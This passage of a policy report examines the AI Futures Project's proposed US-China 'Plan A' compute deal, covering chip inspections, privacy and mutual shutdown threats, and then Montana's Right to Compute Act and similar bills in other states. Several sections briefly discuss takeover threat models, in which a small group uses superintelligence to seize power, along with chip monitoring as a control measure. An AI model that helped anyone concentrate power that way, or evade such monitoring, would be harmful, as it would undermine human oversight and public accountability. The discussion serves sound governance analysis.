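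A physical change to the chip would last longer than a software lock. Suppose that engineers found a way to make consumer chips ten times slower at training without hurting gaming performance. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, they would cancel out the slowdown in about two years. A hundredfold slowdown would last about four. It seems possible to build chips that are bad at AI, but it seems that better training methods would eventually make them useful for it anyway.

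### Are chips like Xanax?

Critics of Plan A warned that it would create a global surveillance state. Alexander replies that American law already treats addictive medicines, such as Xanax and Adderall, in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies must register and admit inspectors, and pharmacies must also guard against theft and enter each sale in a database. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and most people outside the industry hardly notice the rules. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories.

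He expects the plan to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, which would offset a 3 percent increase in about a month. He also guesses that the AI chip industry would go from average regulation to being among the 5 percent most heavily regulated industries. His initial guess was the top 25 percent, and he and a chip expert disagreed widely about this.

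The comparison is fair about the burden on factories, but the medicine rules have not worked especially well. Alexander admits that they cause shortages and that patients often miss doses because of paperwork problems. The rules also failed to prevent the opioid epidemic. From 2006 through 2012, companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills to American pharmacies and other buyers, and reported the shipments to a federal database. The government did too little with this information, and a register of AI chips would be just as useless if nobody acted on it.

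Alexander adds that the Trump administration introduced several similar chip rules in January 2026, including know-your-customer checks and independent testing, and that none of Plan A's critics seemed to mind. But those rules apply to companies that want to sell certain chips to China, while Plan A would apply to every large data center in the US and China, including those that serve only domestic customers.

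Inspecting AI chips differs from inspecting pharmacies in what the inspector could learn. An inspector who checks what a chip is running might be able to read what people have told the AI, whereas counting a pharmacy's pills doesn't reveal what its patients are thinking.

### Who could read the conversations

The main complaint about surveillance in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, is that the network taps would give governments physical access to messages between people and AI systems, in readable form. If AI did most of the world's work, as the plan expects, these messages would cover business strategy, engineering and political campaigns. The essay compares this to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer.

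The plan promises some privacy. Companies would delete some conversations immediately, a policy known as zero data retention, but the plan limits how much computing power can run under it. The essay gives worldwide limits of 100,000 H100-equivalents with full deletion, 100 million with "probabilistic" deletion (presumably companies would keep a random sample), and 100 billion with no promise to delete anything.

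Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, the fully private computing power would come to one H100 for every 83,000 people, and the partly private computing power to one for every 83. The partly private total would be more than four times what the whole world had at the end of 2025, so an ordinary chatbot user might get reasonable privacy, but a company that relied on thousands of the most capable AI workers would not.

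The critic's stronger objection is that governments could drop the promise of privacy and keep the rest of the deal. Each government could shut down the other's chips for breaking the limits on training, but no comparable penalty protects privacy, and neither government has an obvious reason to want one. China has good reason to stop the United States from secretly training a superintelligence, but it loses nothing if the American government reads Americans' conversations. Only courts, voters and the companies would have a reason to enforce the privacy promise.

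Alexander replies that companies already monitor conversations. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada, and OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had debated whether to warn the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Alexander argues that Plan A, with its zero data retention, could give ordinary users more privacy than they have now.

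One of Plan A's authors replied to the essay in the comments, arguing that surveillance would be even worse under three of the project's four alternative plans, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about how they used it. The possible exception was Plan S, an indefinite halt to making AI more capable. The author also said Plan A would still work fairly well with much wider use of zero data retention and without its ban on new open-weight models. The concession on open-weight models is important because people can run them on their own servers, without having to trust anyone's promise to delete their data.

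Another commenter doubted that the plan would change much, since the American government could already spy on conversations with models in large data centers. But a third pointed out that the government now has to ask the company for its records and give a lawful reason. A tap on the cable would let it collect the data without asking. The Oxford scheme could reduce this danger by sending the copied data only to a machine that reports whether the check passed, but that would depend on who controlled the machine's software.

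### Settling disagreements

The essay also argues that Plan A is incomplete, because it explains how each side could punish the other but not how they would first try to settle a dispute. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

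If they had not agreed, either side could have shut down the other's computing, and the other could have done the same in return. The project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear strategy of mutually assured destruction. The critic doubts it would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, so each nuclear power knows when the other has attacked. Nobody has a similar instrument for detecting dangerous AI research, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

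Either government might also use the switch for another purpose. If the American economy depended on AI much more than the Chinese economy did, China could gain an advantage by shutting down both countries' chips. An American president would have to consider this before signing.

The plan's author replied that the team had debated how many rules to include and chose to leave governments to handle disputes case by case. The author added that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, but thought even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race. That may be right, but governments are more likely to accept an off switch for their economies if they know what the other side has to do before using it. Simple first steps would be to require warning periods and ban one method at a time.

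### Would the governments sign?

AI topped the agenda as Presidents Trump and Xi prepared to meet in autumn 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a broad agreement to slow AI unlikely, but thought the two leaders might cooperate on its worst dangers. The plan's supporters don't expect a quick agreement either. Alexander writes that even in the story, politicians don't take the idea seriously until 2028 or 2029.

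The project expects China to accept because it is behind and would gain from a tie. The critic is less sure that China sees itself as losing. China's models are only some months behind, and it leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies an AI economy would need. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's progress to get a mutual agreement.

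An equal deal would be easier for Beijing to accept but harder for Washington. The plan's author conceded in the comments that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. American leaders would have to give up a lead, publish their companies' research and let Chinese inspectors into their data centers, which they would probably do only if they were more afraid of AI than of China.

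Plan A needs politicians who are frightened enough to accept foreign inspectors but still willing to let a dozen companies compete. Politicians that frightened might choose something simpler. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the private companies developing it, and that one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China.

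### Power with and without the plan

Schneider-Joseph objected to strict chip controls because whoever ran them might set up a dictatorship. The AI Futures Project fears the same result from having no controls. It argues that even if companies learned to make superintelligence obey them, a tiny group or a single person would control all of it for some months and could use it to take over the world. Alexander describes a less dramatic version in which one company wins the AI market as Google won search, but also collects most of the money that now goes to workers.

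Under Plan A, the shared limit and the duty to publish research would keep any one company from getting far ahead. Ordinary people would also have a decade to demand protections, such as a share of the income from AI, while their votes and work still gave them influence.

How much better Plan A is depends on how quickly AI improves. At the end of 2026, three American companies have models of similar quality, and Chinese developers are some months behind. If progress stays steady, competition may keep any one of them from dominating, and Plan A would give two governments enormous power to solve a problem that might not arise. If AI research speeds up sharply, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and whoever held it would look much more threatening than the plan's inspectors.

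The plan would also distribute power unevenly, because the United States and China would hold the off switches. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would get data centers and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Brazilians might have several AI companies to choose from, but their government would have little say in what any of those companies could build.

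A commenter on the critical essay objected more generally that any plan that spreads power has a similar version that concentrates it in the hands of the people carrying it out, who have every reason to prefer that version. They could, for example, leave out zero data retention. The plan's author accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, but replied that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than one dictator. This is true as long as the governments remain rivals, but the inspections would not stop American and Chinese leaders from protecting each other's hold on power if they found that more useful.

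The deal could also make a later race worse. Plan A lets the number of AI chips grow while restricting the research companies may do with them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could switch them to the restricted research as soon as the deal broke down. The essay's top limit of 100 billion H100-equivalents is about 4,500 times the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Larsen suggests a version that mainly limits the chips, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. But the extra chips are what other countries would get for joining, and much of what voters would get from the plan.

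## Laws that protect a right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed on April 16, 2025, makes it harder for the state and its local governments to restrict AI chips, which some researchers want governments to license or remove. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes the act as the first law of its kind.

### Montana's test

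The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how a government can restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes. Restrictions that infringe their rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. A narrowly tailored rule restricts little more than it has to. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the government must prove a rule meets these requirements. American courts call this kind of test strict scrutiny and apply it to laws that, for example, punish particular opinions. Most business regulations need only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, which is much easier to show.

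The Act names four compelling interests:

1. making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
2. dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
3. protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) or other harmful synthetic content;
4. preventing or stopping nuisances from data center buildings, such as noise that keeps the neighbors awake.

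The list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept other interests. The definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography, so a pocket calculator and a 100-megawatt data center come under the same test. An earlier version of the bill required a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure. Legislators replaced that requirement with the risk management policy, which operators may write after the system is running.

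The Act protects people from city councils better than from the legislature, because it is an ordinary statute that legislators can repeal or make exceptions to by a simple majority. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places it in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property. Legislators declared that the right follows from the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution, but judges decide what those clauses protect.

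### CubCloud against Missoula

In October 2026 the city of Missoula adopted an ordinance to keep data centers from expanding within its limits. Weiss (2026) reports in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* that the ordinance broadened the definition of a data center to close what city staff called a loophole. The old rules allowed a data center that filled less than half of a building. CubCloud AI, a local company, had computers that took up about 20 percent of its building, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, regardless of floor area.

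CubCloud sued on November 4, with lawyers from the Goldwater Institute, a free-market group in Arizona. The lawyers argue that a blanket rule covering CubCloud can't be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

CubCloud has a good argument if its building is quiet, because the city could limit noise instead. The city could reply that the ordinance restricts only where CubCloud operates, since the company may keep its computers and expand somewhere else. The Act doesn't clearly settle who is right. If CubCloud's reading prevails, a Montana city will need a much better reason to keep out a data center than to keep out a warehouse.

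### Bills in other states

New Hampshire came close to passing a similar law, HB 1124. A House committee approved the bill 15 to 0, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), and the full House passed it in March 2026. The Senate voted in May to send it for further study, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

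In January the same House had rejected an amendment to the state constitution that would have given individuals a right to use computing resources. The amendment said this right "shall not be infringed", the wording of the Second Amendment. The committee voted 17 to 0 against it, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). A later legislature could repeal the right that the House did approve, but not a constitutional amendment.

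An Ohio House committee approved an amended version of HB 392 on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The full House had not passed the bill by August, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the session ends in December. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would restrain state agencies and local governments, but it explicitly exempts the legislature.

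Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that a right-to-compute bill failed in committee in Idaho and that South Dakota was considering one. In March 2026, South Dakota's governor instead signed a law to protect residents from higher utility costs and, according to the title of the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 135* (2026), to "clarify authority to regulate data centers". Legislators in South Carolina have also introduced a right-to-compute bill. None of the right-to-compute bills in these five states appears to have become law.

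### Computing as thought, speech and property

Supporters argue that a right to compute follows from the rights people already have to thought, speech and property. People use computers to work through problems, write, publish and keep private records, and they own the machines. A government that could freely restrict computers could therefore interfere with these rights without openly restricting them. *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, makes this argument and includes privacy among the rights at risk.

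Computers are built from logic gates, simple circuits that combine 0s and 1s. Keith Ammon, who sponsored the New Hampshire bill, compared these gates to letters of the alphabet. Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* quotes him as saying that any combination of gates should be legal unless the government can show a compelling reason to stop it, just as the government can't restrict how people combine letters.

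The analogy between computing and arranging letters works well for programs and personal computers. For example, a Montana city that required 3D printers to check every object for gun parts would probably have to justify the false alarms under the Right to Compute Act. The analogy is weaker for data centers, which can use as much electricity as a town. Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* accepts a limit of this kind, saying people should be left alone as long as they don't harm others or abuse public infrastructure.

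Supporters also want a practical way to challenge bad rules. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) argues that the bill would give innovators one, and CubCloud is now using Montana's law this way.

### Who benefits

Critics reply that these laws mainly protect large companies from local regulation. The Montana Act is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for states to copy. Some supporters say they hope to attract AI companies and data centers. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, said the Act would protect people's rights and help make the state "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment".

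Montana's Right to Compute Act has already left local officials unsure what they can regulate. When Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Yellowstone County, residents worried about water and electricity prices. More than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of the county's voters for any such project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said Mark Morse, the chair of the county commission (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). The Act allows the county to prevent nuisances, but it isn't clear whether higher electricity bills would count as one. A county that can't afford a long lawsuit may give up rules that a court would have upheld.

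So far the critics seem to be right about who uses the law. The best-known disputes over it concern data centers, and no Montana city seems to have tried to restrict home computers. But CubCloud is not a technology giant, and a law that protects individuals from future restrictions would rarely be used before anyone proposes them.

### Is running a model speech?

The First Amendment would protect computing more strongly than a state statute, if it applied. Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger argued that publishing encryption code was speech. Training or running a model is a different act, and *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, explains why the difference matters. An artist who runs an AI model to make a picture is engaged in expression, but a driverless car's software is not when it calculates how to steer, even if writing that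 software was partly expressive.

The article considers a ban on training or using models above a certain size. Supporters could say that the ban targets computation, whatever the model produces, and affects artists only incidentally. Courts are generally more willing to uphold such laws. For example, a city may limit the volume of all outdoor concerts, but not of jazz concerts alone. Opponents could answer that the models people most want to regulate produce text, images and music, so the harm to expression would be much more than incidental.

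A 1983 Supreme Court decision helps the opponents. The Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used to print publications. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. The Court objected both to singling out the press for a special tax and to taxing so few papers. The government therefore can't avoid the First Amendment just by regulating the materials of speech. A cap on AI chips would be easier to defend because it would also apply to drug companies and banks, but a cap only on models that write or draw would look more like Minnesota's tax.

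### What gun rights still allow

The right to own a gun has a firmer basis than the right to compute because it is in the federal Constitution. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention, which has never been called, must propose any amendment, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it. Yet the United States licenses gun dealers, some states require purchase permits, and civilians can't buy new machine guns.

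In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defense. It also indicated that the government could set conditions on gun sales, keep guns from felons and ban "dangerous and unusual weapons". The right covers weapons in common use for lawful purposes. In 2022 the Court stopped New York from requiring people to show a special need before carrying a handgun, but left room for licenses open to anyone who meets clear conditions.

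A similar right to compute would protect phones and laptops, and probably gaming computers. It would not obviously protect a cluster of ten thousand H100s, and even if it did, requiring a license might still be legal if every qualified operator could get one. It would rule out the bans that Togelius and Doctorow feared most, but not limits on the largest systems.

The common-use test would also protect more computers as powerful ones became cheaper, just when a government worried about better training methods wanted to lower its limits. An early ban could have the opposite effect by keeping AI chips uncommon, as early restrictions helped to do with machine guns.

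### A cap of eight H100s in Montana

Suppose a Montana city prohibited anyone from owning more than eight H100s, the limit MIRI's leaders have suggested for unmonitored chips, and a company that uses nine to design medicines sued under the Act.

The city would first have to show a compelling interest. The Act doesn't list preventing an AI catastrophe as one, but a court could recognize it. The Act's preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may endanger public health and safety.

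Necessity would be much harder to prove. At 40 percent of full speed, nine H100s would take nearly 90 years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The city could argue that training methods are improving, but the company would reply that the city can wait to act until the danger is closer. MIRI's leaders chose a low limit as a precaution, but a court applying this test would want evidence that a ninth chip makes a meaningful difference to the risk.

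The cap would probably fail on narrow tailoring too. It would prevent a hospital from running Kimi K3 on its own computers, since the model needs 18 H100s. The city could instead let people own more chips if they registered them and allowed inspections, which is closer to what MIRI wants. The Act also covers permits, so this rule would face the same test, but it would be more likely to pass. A rule that applied only to ten thousand chips or more would be even more likely to pass.

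The Act would not block the cap if Congress passed it. The Act restrains only state and local government, and one section excludes any effect on federal law. Even without that section, valid federal laws and treaties would override state law under the US Constitution. Montana lost a similar dispute over guns. Its 2009 law declared guns made and kept in the state exempt from federal regulation, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that federal law still applied.

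A treaty could have the same effect if two-thirds of the Senate consented, though Congress might also have to pass a law before courts could enforce it. Neither a treaty nor an act of Congress can override the First Amendment, and the Fifth Amendment might require the government to compensate owners forced to hand over their chips.

Montana could still refuse to help enforce the cap. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled in favor of two sheriffs, one of them from Montana, who objected to a federal law that made local officers run background checks on handgun buyers. If Montana did refuse, federal inspectors would have to enforce the cap themselves, and they would have trouble finding small installations, such as nine chips in a Missoula office.
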